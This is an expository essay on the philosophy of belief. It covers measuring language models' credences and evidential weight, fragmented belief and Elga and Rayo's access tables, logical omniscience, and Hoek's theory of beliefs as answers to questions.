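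Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that a model's stated probabilities match its latent belief on average. A model might value points 3.5 times as much when the patient is ill, and overstate the odds of illness by the same factor. It would then report a probability of 0.6 when its credence was 0.3, and under their method would look like an honest model that took the points at face value. The two factors would match only by coincidence, so the honest interpretation is more plausible, but the choices do not rule out the other.

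Some researchers estimate a model's credences without utilities by asking it the same question many times and counting its answers. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials and is therefore assigned a credence of about 95%. This method also assumes something about what the model is trying to do, because an agent that only wanted to be right would name the most likely director every time, whether its credence was 51% or 95%. Keeling and Street think it quite possible that language models have credences and that current methods generally get them wrong.

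### Equal predictions that respond differently to evidence

An observer who knows an agent's utilities can still miss part of a belief by looking only at one-off choices. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen twenty heads in forty. If both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, their probability of heads on the next toss after *k* heads in *n* tosses is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 0.5 for both people, so they accept the same bets on the next toss. But if that toss lands heads, the first person's probability rises to 0.6 and the second's only to about 0.51.

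Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They measured both in nine open-weight models, from 8 to 397 billion parameters in size. A model read either a full record of coin tosses, outcome by outcome, or a summary that gave only the totals. The researchers then added the same sixteen new tosses to each, with heads in either a quarter or three quarters of them, and asked for an estimate. They calculated the weight as

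*w* = *m* × *a*/*S*,

where *m* is the number of new tosses, *a* is how strongly the final estimate still follows the old proportion of heads, and *S* is how strongly it follows the new one. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses have a weight of 64 in either form.

In the six smaller models, the researchers compared records and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced estimates within 0.02 of each other. In four of these models, further tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In a fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after the record. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose estimate moved by a similar amount after both, and only when the question was about the next toss.

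The nine models gave 64 tosses a weight of 20 to 53 when the tosses were presented as a record and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest models' weights were no closer to 64 than the smallest models'. The weight also changed with the wording of the question. The largest model gave a summary of 64 tosses a weight of 9 when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

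The gap between summaries and records nearly disappeared when models reasoned in writing first. Three of them wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw a summary or a record. They used their written count even when it was wrong. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the corresponding record.

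Li and colleagues infer that the nine models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and estimate its weight again from whatever text they reread. In an experiment that supports this, the researchers altered the internal activity of two 8-billion-parameter models so that the models gave the answer a different record of coin tosses would have produced. Sixteen new tosses removed at least 88% of the change in one model and 76% in the other, whereas a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, though, the implanted answer lasted about as well as a natural one. These results all concern coin tosses, where the right answer is easy to calculate, and the weights may differ for messier evidence such as a medical history.

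A coarse-grained theory of belief can represent weight. The two people with the coin have the same credence in heads on the next toss but different credences in longer sequences. The first gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the second about 0.256. The first should therefore accept a bet that wins 2.6 points on two heads and otherwise loses one, and the second should decline it. A richer set of bets would thus reveal how an ideal agent will respond to later evidence. A language model may not respond as its bets imply, so an experimenter has to supply the new evidence and ask again. The record and the summary contain the same information about the coin's bias, so if a model revises its estimate differently after each, no single set of credences about the coin, updated in the standard way, will predict both revisions.

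## Fragmented belief: information available for some choices and not others

Most people who read English can spell "dreamt", but many get stuck when asked for an English word that ends in MT. *Fragmentation and Information Access* points out that if a friend had told them beforehand that "dreamt" is such a word, they might have thought they already knew that. Like Juliet, who recognised Romeo's number at home but could not recall it in the phone booth, they have information that guides some of their choices and not others.

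Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes a similar failure at chess. A poor player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone explains the mistake by pointing out that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, that the player then has only two replies, and that each of them allows mate. The player already knew all of this. Together these facts entail that the move was a blunder, so on a coarse-grained theory of belief, anyone who believes them all in a single belief state already believes that it was a blunder.

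Standard decision theory also gives bad advice to people who are not logically omniscient. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives an example in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note would plainly be reasonable. But the standard theory assigns Watson a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including the solution, so it counts reaching for the note as a small waste of effort.

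### Ignorance about words

Stalnaker's first reply, which is metalinguistic, extends his treatment of the whistle-pigs to logic and mathematics. It treats apparent ignorance of these subjects as ignorance about language. In Schwarz's example, someone who doubts that a dodecahedron has twelve faces may not know what "dodecahedron" means. The word could have meant something else, so a coarse-grained theorist can allow that someone doesn't know its meaning.

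Stalnaker saw that this reply was not enough. In a passage of *Inquiry* that Bjerring and Tang (2023) quote in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, he considers someone who has learned the axioms and rules of a system of logic. This person knows that each axiom sentence expresses a truth, and that the rules lead from truths only to truths. These are facts about sentences, and they imply that every theorem is true. If people believe whatever follows from their beliefs, this person recognises every theorem on sight, which nobody can do.

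Bjerring and Tang also report an objection from the philosopher Hartry Field. One person thinks that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with compass and straightedge, and another thinks that a certain map needs more than four colours. Neither belief can be true, but the first person picks up a compass and the second picks up coloured pencils. Field doubts that their attitudes to sentences explain this difference. A defender of that explanation could answer that anyone who thinks a sentence is true will pick up the tools that its familiar words suggest.

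That answer doesn't help with the chess player, who had no uncertainty about words. Schwarz also describes explaining to a ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 whenever the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* equals 10*a* + *b*, which is 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is divisible by 3, the whole number is divisible by 3 whenever *a* + *b* is. According to Schwarz, the daughter already knew every step, even if each is read as a claim about numerals. The explanation helped her put together what she knew.

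### Why incoherent credences do not help

A theorist could represent Watson's ignorance by giving him credences in sentences without requiring them to obey the rules of probability. Watson could then have a low credence in a sentence that states the solution. But without any restrictions, he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which would be irrational for anyone who understands "and". So the theory should require people to respect obvious entailments but allow them to miss the rest. Elga and Rayo say that a credence function *q* respects an entailment from *A* to *B* when *q*(*A*) ≤ *q*(*B*).

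They show that no such requirement is possible. Take a proof in which each line obviously entails the next. Someone who respects every step has

*q*(*A*₁) ≤ *q*(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(*A*ₙ),

and therefore *q*(*A*₁) ≤ *q*(*A*ₙ), however long the proof is and however surprising its last line. Suppose a student has a credence of 0.95 in the first line of a proof and 0.5 in the theorem, which is twenty steps later. The student's credence has to fall by 0.45 in total, so at least one obvious step must lower it by 0.0225 or more. A theorist could tolerate small drops of this kind, but would then also have to tolerate someone who is slightly more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny".

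Incoherent credences also make it unclear what the theory predicts. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of the left hand, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If the pianist's credences are incoherent, this act can have a different expected utility under each description, so the theorist must choose a description before predicting what the pianist will do. Elga and Rayo think this problem may have a solution, but any theory of this kind needs to provide one.

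Some theorists add impossible worlds, in which contradictions can be true, to the possibilities that a person takes seriously. Schwarz asks which impossible situation the chess player had in mind. The player might have thought that the bishop could not move, or that its move was not a threat. Neither is plausible; the player had the information and failed to use it.

### From one map to an atlas

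David Lewis described a different failure in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping, consistent fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were roughly parallel.

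Stalnaker used the same idea in *Inquiry* to explain why people fail to draw logical consequences from their beliefs. A person can be in two stable belief states at once, one that explains what they do in some contexts or with some kinds of action, and another that explains what they do elsewhere. Each state is a set of possible worlds, so within each state the person believes whatever that state entails. But someone who believes one premise in one state and a second premise in the other may not believe what follows from both.

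Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, thinks philosophers undersell fragmentation when they present it only as a defence against logical omniscience. In one example, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. In another, the power failed during a film, and a friend of Egan's went upstairs to check email on a computer instead. The friend went upstairs deliberately, which made sense only for someone who expected the computer to work. Yet the friend knew that the computer needed electricity, and slapped their forehead when it wouldn't turn on. Lucille's failure involves no reasoning and the friend's involves very little, so a better theory of logic would not explain either.

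Egan also explains why allowing a single belief state to be inconsistent is not enough. Suppose that Lewis, standing on Nassau Street, points across the street when someone asks which way is north, but on the train he points along the tracks. In each place he acts like someone with an ordinary map, but the two maps disagree. Someone who thought Princeton had an impossible layout might instead choose directions at random or read up on strange geometries. Ramsey described belief as a single map by which we steer, and Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's image of an atlas to replace it.

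An observer can't predict what Lewis will do from his atlas alone. Someone who had the same two maps but used each where Lewis used the other would point in different directions. A theory therefore has to specify when a person uses each map, and for what. The place and time may not determine this. Egan describes Ron, an expert chess player who gives his friends sincere but terrible advice while he is winning his own game. Different belief states guide his moves and his advice at the same moment.

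### The access table

Elga and Rayo's access tables list the credences that guide a person in each kind of choice situation, or choice condition. For example, a puzzle solver might be trying to complete a six-letter word ending in MT. *D* is the proposition that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T. The numbers here are illustrative, because Elga and Rayo say only that the credence in *D* is high in some conditions and low in others.

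| Choice condition | Credence in *D* |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 |
| Working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | 0.02 |
| Using "dreamt" in an essay | 0.99 |

Each row of the full table contains a credence function that covers all propositions and obeys the rules of probability. Under the fragmented choice rule, a person in a given choice condition should pick an option with the highest expected utility according to that condition's row. Suppose the right word wins a point, a wrong one loses a point, and a blank scores zero. In the first row, writing "dreamt" is worth an expected 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 points, so a solver who has the word in mind should write it. In the second row, it is worth 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, so the solver should leave the blanks. Both choices are rational under the rule. For a person with only one row, the rule is the same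 as in standard decision theory.

The coarse-grained theory's predictions still hold within a row. A person acts on whatever the row's information entails, and a credence that explains one choice should also explain another in the same row. But an observer can't assume that credences stay the same from one row to another. Even a change of wording could bring something to mind that moves the person to a different row and affects their choice. An observer can therefore predict less from an access table than from a single credence function until they have worked out which choices belong in the same row.

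Elga and Rayo give no method for drawing these boundaries, but they want conditions narrow enough to capture most of a person's rational dispositions and broad enough that the table is still a reasonably systematic description. Other philosophers explain many of the same cases by tying beliefs to questions. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, denies that fragments explain anything.

An access table records whether a person can use some information promptly, without specifying how they store it, so its rows do not have to match separate parts of the mind. *Fragmentation and Information Access* compares a person to a bookseller whose customers want books quickly and may not care whether a book comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand.

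### Low credence without disbelief

The second row of the table gives *D* a credence of 0.02, which, read literally, means the solver is 98% sure that "dreamt" is not an English word with that spelling. Bjerring and Tang find it more natural to say that someone who can't think of the word has no credence in *D* at all, but a standard credence function must assign *D* a number.

Elga and Rayo therefore deny that anyone can read beliefs directly from the rows. If a high credence in at least one row were enough for belief, the solver would believe both *D* and its opposite. If belief required a high credence in every row, the solver would not believe *D*, despite spelling the word correctly whenever it comes up. Elga and Rayo propose instead that an observer should attribute a set of beliefs and other attitudes when the behaviour it predicts is similar enough to the behaviour that the whole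 table predicts. Overall, the solver behaves like someone who believes *D*. The solver writes "dreamt" without hesitation, recognises it in print, would say yes if someone asked whether it ends in MT, and does not tend to cross it out as a misspelling.

An experimenter also could not measure the credence of 0.02 by offering a bet on *D*, because describing the bet would bring "dreamt" to mind. The evidence for the low credence is that the solver leaves the blanks empty. A row's low credence may therefore mean only that some information is not helping with a particular choice.

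Some tables do not support a simple belief report. *Fragmentation and Information Access* describes a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face. If we say the witness is unsure, we wrongly predict hesitation in both tasks. Saying that the witness believes both things is incomplete, because that report would also fit a second witness who picks beardless men and describes a bearded one to the artist. A table distinguishes the two witnesses by recording which information each uses for which task.

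### Logical competence across the table

Elga and Rayo use the metalinguistic reply inside each row to explain how a person can be ignorant of logic even in a single row, although every row is coherent. In some possible worlds, people use "and" differently, and the sentence "it is sunny and windy" is true although "it is sunny" is not. A person who learns logic learns that the actual world is not like this.

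A competent person does not need this information about all sentences at once. In Elga and Rayo's simple model, someone who understands "and", "or" and "not" must be certain, in each row, that these words work normally for the sentences that are salient in it, meaning those the person is attending to. Suppose someone is attending to "it is sunny" and to "it is windy and raining" as a whole, but not to "it is raining" by itself. They must see that "it is sunny, and it is windy and raining" entails "it is windy and raining". They do not have to see that "it is windy and raining" entails "it is raining" until they attend to that last sentence.

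This avoids the problem with proofs, because each obvious step can be available in some row even if no row contains all the steps. Elga and Rayo's example is Gottlob Frege, whose system of logic contained a contradiction that Bertrand Russell pointed out in a 1902 letter. Frege understood his axioms and could follow each simple inference from them. But the information that revealed the contradiction was available only in rows where Russell's example was salient, and Frege had not considered that example.

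The model's requirements are still demanding. In a case that Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a card player considers whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The player's credences are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart and 1/52 for the ace of hearts. The model requires a credence of 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52 that the card will be an ace or a heart, but a sensible player may not have worked this out. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, Egan (2021) objects that everyone Egan knows, including some logically sophisticated people, would still fail to meet the model's requirements. Egan would prefer to judge competence on a scale rather than as pass or fail. Elga and Rayo accept that the model is too simple, and expect a realistic account of what people find obvious to be messy.

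### Watson's bet

Elga and Rayo also use access tables to explain how someone can learn by thinking. Moriarty arranges for an associate to offer Watson a bet on a complicated sentence. If *S* means that it is sunny and *W* that it is windy, the sentence is

((*S* and not *W*) or *S*) and (not (*W* and *S*) and ((*S* and *W*) or *W*)).

The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true, but the sentence can't be true. Its first part, "(*S* and not *W*) or *S*", is true exactly when it is sunny, and its last part, "(*S* and *W*) or *W*", is true exactly when it is windy. The middle part denies that it is both sunny and windy.

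Watson does not see this immediately. If pounds measure his utility and his credence in the sentence is *p*, the bet is worth 100*p* − 5 pounds, so he should accept it if *p* is above 0.05. Elga and Rayo show how *p* could be this high with a model in which Watson first treats the truth of each sentence as an independent toss of a fair coin, then takes account only of the logic of the sentences salient to him. If only the complicated sentence is salient, his credence is one half and the bet is worth £45. If several sentences are salient, including this one but not all of its parts, his credence is at least 1/2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of salient sentences. With four, it is at least 1/16, and the bet is still worth at least £1.25. Watson can therefore accept a certain loss without breaking the rule for logical competence.

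But Watson decides to think first. He attends to "*S*" and "not *W*", and this gives him the information that "*S* and not *W*" is true exactly when both are. He conditionalises on this information, ruling out every world where it is false and rescaling his credences in the rest so that they add up to 1. Next he attends to "*S* and not *W*" together with "*S*", and finds that the first part of Moriarty's sentence is true exactly when "*S*" is. He works through the other parts in the same way. By the end he has ruled out every world where the whole sentence is true, so his credence in it is zero. The bet is worth −£5, and he declines.

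Elga and Rayo treat thinking as an option that Watson can compare with accepting or declining. If he expects thinking to settle whether the sentence is true, he expects to take the bet only when it would win. Deciding later is then worth 95*p* pounds, compared with 100*p* − 5 for accepting now. The gain from thinking is 5(1 − *p*), or £2.50 at a credence of one half. If the effort of thinking outweighs that gain, accepting immediately is the better choice. Watson's answer can therefore depend on how much time he has and how much he minds the effort, even if his information about the weather stays the same. An experimenter who ignores time and effort could mistake a hurried answer for a settled belief.

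Weighing up whether to think also takes thought, so a person who had to do it every time would never begin thinking. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this threat of a regress, and they intend the choice rule as an outside assessment of Watson's decision, so he doesn't have to calculate these expected utilities himself.

In Elga and Rayo's simple model, each new piece of logical information updates every row of Watson's table, and he never forgets it. Once he works out that the sentence is contradictory, he should reject it in an exam next week as well as in today's bet. Egan questions why every row has to change, since changing only the row that guides the bet would explain Watson's refusal. Elga and Rayo suggest that a more general model would probably update only some of the rows.

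### The objection from local omniscience

Bjerring and Tang argue that fragmentation leaves too much logical knowledge within each fragment. Suppose that, in one fragment, someone knows the premises of a proof and the rules it uses. The premises are true and the rules hold in every world in that fragment, so the first derived line is true in all of them too. The same reasoning applies to each later line, so the person knows the conclusion in that fragment, however long the proof is. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce theorems that no ordinary person would recognise.

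A defender could say that people never have even a few premises and rules in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang think this would make ordinary competence impossible to explain. It would give us no reason to expect someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, to conclude that Rome has many fountains. In the chess example, it also seems odd to say that a player looking at the board has the positions of the pieces in separate fragments. Soysal, quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, makes this point and calls it ad hoc to explain every such failure by fragmentation.

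Elga and Rayo's requirement covers only salient sentences, so it does not provide a general rule of inference. Bjerring and Tang reply that first-year logic students learn general rules, such as the rule that whenever "*A*" and "if *A*, then *B*" are both true, "*B*" is true. This information covers every sentence, including those a student has never considered. A student who has it in some row therefore knows, in that row, everything that follows by the rule from what the student already knows there.

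Elga and Rayo can answer part of this objection by appealing to salience. Bjerring and Tang anticipate this answer and doubt that it works. If two simple sentences, *P* and *Q*, are salient together with their conjunction, "*P* and *Q*", it is hard to see why the slightly longer "*Q* and (*P* and *Q*)" should not be salient too. Elga and Rayo also say that each step of a train of thought makes its conclusion salient. But each step takes time, so the longer sentence can come to mind a moment later, when the person is in a new choice condition. Watson needed a chain of such moments to evaluate the bet.

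Elga and Rayo need a different answer to the example of the logic student, and their account of belief suggests one, although they do not apply it to this case. If a belief depends on the whole table, the student can believe the general rule by stating it, defending it and applying it to examples, even if no row gives it credence 1. The student's conduct supports this answer, because someone guided by a row that contained the full rule would bet correctly on any theorem derivable by it, and no student does that. Elga and Rayo treat one of Frege's beliefs in a similar way. Frege believed that every concept has an extension, a set of the things that fall under it. This is true in no possible world, so no row could give it a credence above zero. They count Frege as believing it mainly because of what he was disposed to say and infer.

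This answer implies that a student who says, with full understanding, that the rule holds for all sentences has no row, even while saying it, that contains all the information in that statement. Anyone who thinks a sincere statement normally reveals the information guiding the speaker at that moment therefore has a reason to prefer Bjerring and Tang's side.

### Combining three facts but not eight

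Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds, but still too crude. People can often combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, yet fail with seven or eight. The theory predicts that someone with all eight facts in one row will act on everything those facts entail, and that someone with each fact in a separate row cannot combine even two.

Elga and Rayo could reply with a larger table. Eight facts form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three. The table could have a row for each pair and each set of three, in which the person attends to only those facts and has access to all of them, but no row that contains all eight. This would give the right predictions for a single moment. But over time, the person could combine two facts, add a third to the result, and continue until all eight were together. To prevent this, Elga and Rayo would have to let people forget intermediate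 results or fail to carry them from one row to another. They say that the theory is compatible with imperfect memory, but their simple model leaves it out. The larger table also doesn't explain why the limit is three facts rather than eight.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* looks to how a system handles its representations to explain why information is available for some choices and not others. The article describes a machine that receives two formulas and has a limited time to turn the first into the second by applying a rule. It may have time to get from formula 1 to formula 2, or from 2 to 3, but not from 1 to 3. The machine's speed explains this limit, without supposing that it has several belief states. Stalnaker himself accepts that limits on computation can keep information out of reach without fragmentation. The article does not give a detailed account of human reasoning,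 which would need evidence about memory and mental effort as well as about choices.

Elga and Rayo could accept such an account as an explanation of why a person's table has the rows it has, since they take no position on the mechanism. But the article also claims that the rows can lead to false predictions. In one of Lewis's fragments, Nassau Street ran east–west and was parallel to the railway, which entails that the railway ran east–west. If that fragment guided him on Nassau Street, he should have said so there. Someone in his position might instead have said that the railway ran north–south, because he had never worked out what followed from his other two beliefs. In that case, Lewis's two fragments would not be enough, and the table would need a separate row for questions about the railway.

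## Belief as answers to questions

If an access table for Lewis needs a separate row for questions about the railway, it may be simpler to attach his beliefs to questions directly. On Hoek's theory, every belief answers a particular question and guides a choice only if the choice raises that question. For example, someone buying eggs for a carbonara for four faces the question of how many eggs go into it. They will buy half a dozen if they think the answer is five, or a dozen if they think it is eight.

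Stalnaker considered this approach in 1991 but did not see how to extend it beyond answering questions. It suits the staff of an information booth, but he wanted an account of belief for "all kinds of agents". Hoek responds by using only options and utilities to define when a choice raises a question, so a choice can raise a question that nobody has put into words.

### How a choice raises a question

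In the formal theory, a question divides all possible worlds into non-overlapping cells, each of which is a complete answer. In the wine example, "What is for dinner?" has three cells: chicken, beef and herring. Several cells together form a partial answer, such as "not beef". The content of a belief is a question paired with an answer to it, which Hoek calls a quizposition. Two beliefs can therefore be true in exactly the same worlds but differ in content because they answer different questions.

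A choice raises a question if each option's utility is constant across the worlds in each of the question's cells, so that a complete answer settles what each option would yield. The guest's choice of wine raises "What is for dinner?" because the columns of the payoff table are the cells of that question. It does not raise "Is dinner beef?", because the "no" cell includes both chicken and herring, and red wine has utility 0 with chicken and −1 with herring. The choice also raises every more detailed version of "What is for dinner?", such as "What is for dinner, and is it raining?", because dividing a column further leaves its utilities unchanged.

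Under the classical principle, a belief leads people to avoid dominated options in every choice. Hoek's inquisitive belief-action principle limits this to choices that raise the question the belief answers.

### Juliet's two questions

The proposition that Romeo's number ends in 6300 answers at least two questions. "Whose number ends in 6300?" puts two worlds in the same cell if the same people have numbers with that ending in both. "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" has 10,000 cells, one for each possible ending. Juliet's information covers many cells of the first question, one for each list of people that includes Romeo, but only one cell of the second. Hoek holds that she has the belief that answers the first question but not the one that answers the second, although both would be true in the same worlds.

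In the phone booth, suppose that the first six digits are settled, and that reaching Romeo is worth 1 point, a wrong number −1, and hanging up 0. The value of each option then depends on the last four digits, so the choice raises the second question but not the first. If nobody's number ends in 6300, for instance, Romeo's might end in 5111 or 5112, and dialling 5111 would reach him in only one of those cases. Her belief about whose number ends in 6300 therefore gives her no guidance, and she stops dialling.

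Her choice at home is less straightforward. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, who criticise the theory in *Idle Questions* (2024), point out that this choice depends on who called, and that someone else's number might have the same ending. To avoid this problem, they suppose that nobody else's does and that Juliet knows it. In their illustration, going out to contact Romeo is worth 5 if he called and −1 if he did not, while staying at home is worth −20 if he called and 0 if he did not. If Juliet believes that he called, staying at home is dominated.

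Hoek thinks this explains more than an access table does. Elga and Rayo specify choice conditions separately from what a person believes, but Hoek works out when a belief applies from the belief's content and the options. If Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they will keep her healthy, we expect the belief to guide her at every meal. A theory on which beliefs guide people only in separately specified conditions would not lead us to expect this.

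### Two rules for combining beliefs

One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question settles the smaller one. For example, "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?" The first rule, closure under parthood, is that someone who believes an answer to a question also believes whatever that answer implies about the question's parts. So someone who believes, in answer to "What is the date?", that it is the 13th of March also believes that it is March.

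This rule follows from the principle about action. Any choice that raises the question about the month also raises the more detailed question about the date. A belief about the date therefore guides every choice that a belief about the month would guide. By the Duck Principle, anyone with the right dispositions has the belief about the month.

The second rule, partial closure under conjunction, applies when someone has one belief about a whole question and another about one of its parts. Suppose you believe that Beth's house number is 22, in answer to "What is Beth's address?", and that she lives on Broad Street, in answer to "What street does Beth live on?" The rule implies that you also believe her address is 22 Broad Street. Hoek defends the rule in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2024) by considering someone who is unsure whether Beth lives at 22 Broad Street or 22 High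 Street. It seems to follow that this person is unsure what street she lives on.

The formal argument for the second rule resembles the one about the guest who picks white wine and then considers a bet. Kipper and colleagues note that the argument assumes someone who picks an option when it stands alone will still pick it as part of a larger decision.

### Missed consequences and inconsistent beliefs

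Neither rule applies to two beliefs about questions that have nothing in common. Hoek takes an experiment from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick as an example. One group of students in Arizona estimated the yearly number of murders in Detroit, and another estimated the number in Michigan, which contains Detroit. The median answers were 200 for Detroit and 100 for Michigan. Hoek imagines a student, Mandy, who guesses 150 for Michigan. When someone mentions Detroit, she replies that Detroit alone had over 200, so the figure for Michigan must be much higher.

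On the classical view, Mandy's belief about Detroit should have ruled out her first guess, but on Hoek's theory it need not, because neither number determines the other. The mention of Detroit leads her to consider a larger question, "How many murders were there in Detroit and in Michigan?" To form a view on it, she need only accept that some pair of numbers is correct. By the second rule, this view includes her belief about Detroit, which leaves only pairs in which Michigan's number is also above 200. By the first rule, she now believes that Michigan's number is above 200. She has learned nothing new about the world, but her information about Detroit can now guide choices about Michigan. The connection should also last, so that if she later hears that Detroit had at least 250 murders, she will revise her view of Michigan as well.

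Alternatively, suppose that someone tells Mandy that Michigan had only 120 murders, and she accepts this without thinking of Detroit. Her beliefs are now inconsistent. Someone then offers her two bets. The first wins a point if Michigan had fewer than 150 murders, the second wins a point if Detroit had more than 200, and each loses three points otherwise. Each looks like a sure win to her, so she accepts both, but she can win at most one and will lose at least two points in total. If someone instead offers the bets as a package, she has to consider the murder counts in both places together. She has no view on that combined question, and she cannot form one without giving up one of her beliefs.

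It can be difficult to find the question that connects two beliefs. Hoek gives the example of a puzzle in which Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George, who is married. The question is whether an unmarried person is looking at a married person. In a study by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 86% of participants said there was not enough information to tell. But the answer is yes, because if Kate is married, Jack is looking at a married person, and if she is not, she is an unmarried person looking at George. "Either Kate is married or she is not" is true in every world, so it rules nothing out, but it helps because it prompts people to consider the two cases separately.

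This also gives Hoek an argument against explaining deduction purely as the combining of fragments. Combining nine axioms from nine fragments takes eight steps, whether the conclusion is that the order of multiplication makes no difference or that Fermat's last theorem is true, which took mathematicians centuries to prove. The number of steps therefore doesn't measure how difficult the reasoning is.

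### A connected web

The two rules allow for inconsistency, but they connect beliefs more closely than fragmentation does. "What are the capitals of Europe?" and "What are the capitals of Asia?" share a part, the capitals of Turkey and Russia. A person therefore can't believe that Turkey's capital is Istanbul in answer to one question and Ankara in answer to the other. Two questions with no common part may each overlap with a third, so a change in one view can affect a distant one through a chain of others. Hoek calls the result a web and sees no principled place to divide it into fragments.

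Several connected beliefs can still be inconsistent when taken together. Hoek's example is someone who thinks that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, and Cob is taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs are consistent and have a person in common, but all three can't be true. By contrast, a fragmented believer may believe something in one fragment and its opposite in another. Hoek thinks this allows too much inconsistency for ordinary people, because we can normally infer something about what a person doesn't believe from what they do believe.

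As a person forms views on more questions, the web becomes more connected. Someone with a view on every question would be logically omniscient, so the classical believer is a limiting case of Hoek's theory.

Seth Yalcin's earlier version (2018) does not require this sort of agreement between questions. Yalcin describes questions as setting the resolution of a person's belief state. Mandelkern (2026) explains in the handout *Mind & Language* that the possibilities someone distinguishes determine which of their beliefs are available. Suppose an absent-minded detective thinks the butler committed a murder and has never thought of the chauffeur. The detective has an answer to "Was it the butler or not?" but may have none to "Was it the butler, the chauffeur or neither?" For Yalcin, deductive thought generally involves increasing the resolution until the premises and the conclusion are both in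 view.

Yalcin's model lets someone believe that it is the 13th of March, in answer to a question about the date, without believing that it is March, in answer to a question about the month. Mandelkern describes a case in which this freedom looks useful, though it may seem excessive. Susie holds 450 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery, and 550 other people hold one each. A sensible person might say no when asked whether Susie will win, but say Susie when asked who will win. On Yalcin's model, both answers can be beliefs. On Hoek's, they can't both be, because whether Susie will win is part of the question of who will win. Hoek could reply that these are guesses and not beliefs of the kind that guide action. At a credence of 0.45, the person should refuse an even bet on Susie, whichever question came first.

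### The card code

The first rule has an awkward consequence for easily memorised facts. Kipper and colleagues describe Chip, who knows the three-digit security code on his debit card. If a bank teller asks for it, he says "107" without hesitation. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so "Is the code prime?" is part of that question. Because 107 is prime, the theory implies that Chip believes his code is prime. By the same reasoning, he believes that it is the 28th prime and that it differs from another prime by two.

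The problem affects predictions of Chip's actions as well as descriptions of his beliefs. Suppose someone offers him a bet in which he wins a point if his code is prime and loses a point if it is not. The code determines the result, so the choice raises the question "What is the code?" Accepting is better in every world where the code is 107, so the principle predicts that Chip will accept at once, even if he has never considered whether 107 is prime.

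The theory would avoid this prediction if Chip's belief answered only "Is the code 107?", because a "no" would leave open whether the code was prime. But Chip can produce the code as well as confirm it, so he seems to have an answer to the larger question. Mandy could miss the consequence about Michigan only because neither of her two questions was part of the other. Hoek's believer can't miss a consequence that concerns part of the original question, however difficult the mathematics is.

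Kipper and colleagues argue that the second rule also undermines the explanation of Juliet's behaviour. At home she believes that the answer to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?" is yes. That question is part of "What is Romeo's number?" In the phone booth she dials 212-529, so she apparently has a partial answer to the larger question. The second rule combines the two beliefs, so Juliet should believe that the number is 212-529-6300 and finish dialling.

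Restricting the larger question to the last four digits does not solve the problem. If Juliet has any view about them, even the trivial view that some ending is correct, the second rule adds the belief that the ending is 6300. Hoek could deny that she has even the trivial view, since he thinks forming a view on a question is an achievement that takes mental resources. But he also holds that people who believe the trivial answer to a question avoid sets of bets about it that are sure to lose money. Suppose someone sells a ticket for each of the 10,000 possible endings, and the ticket with the correct ending pays £1. Juliet would surely not pay £2 for the full set, which by Hoek's standard is some evidence that she has the trivial view.

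### Possible replies

A defender could borrow Stalnaker's metalinguistic reply and say that Chip believes his code is prime, but not that the sentence "the code is prime" is true. Kipper and colleagues object that this is hard to accept if Chip understands the sentence. The reply also works only when his choice depends on the sentence. If Chip is deciding whether to switch to a prime code for security, his choice depends on whether his present code is prime, whatever the English words mean. If the reply did work, a defender of the classical view could use it too, which would weaken the case for bringing in questions.

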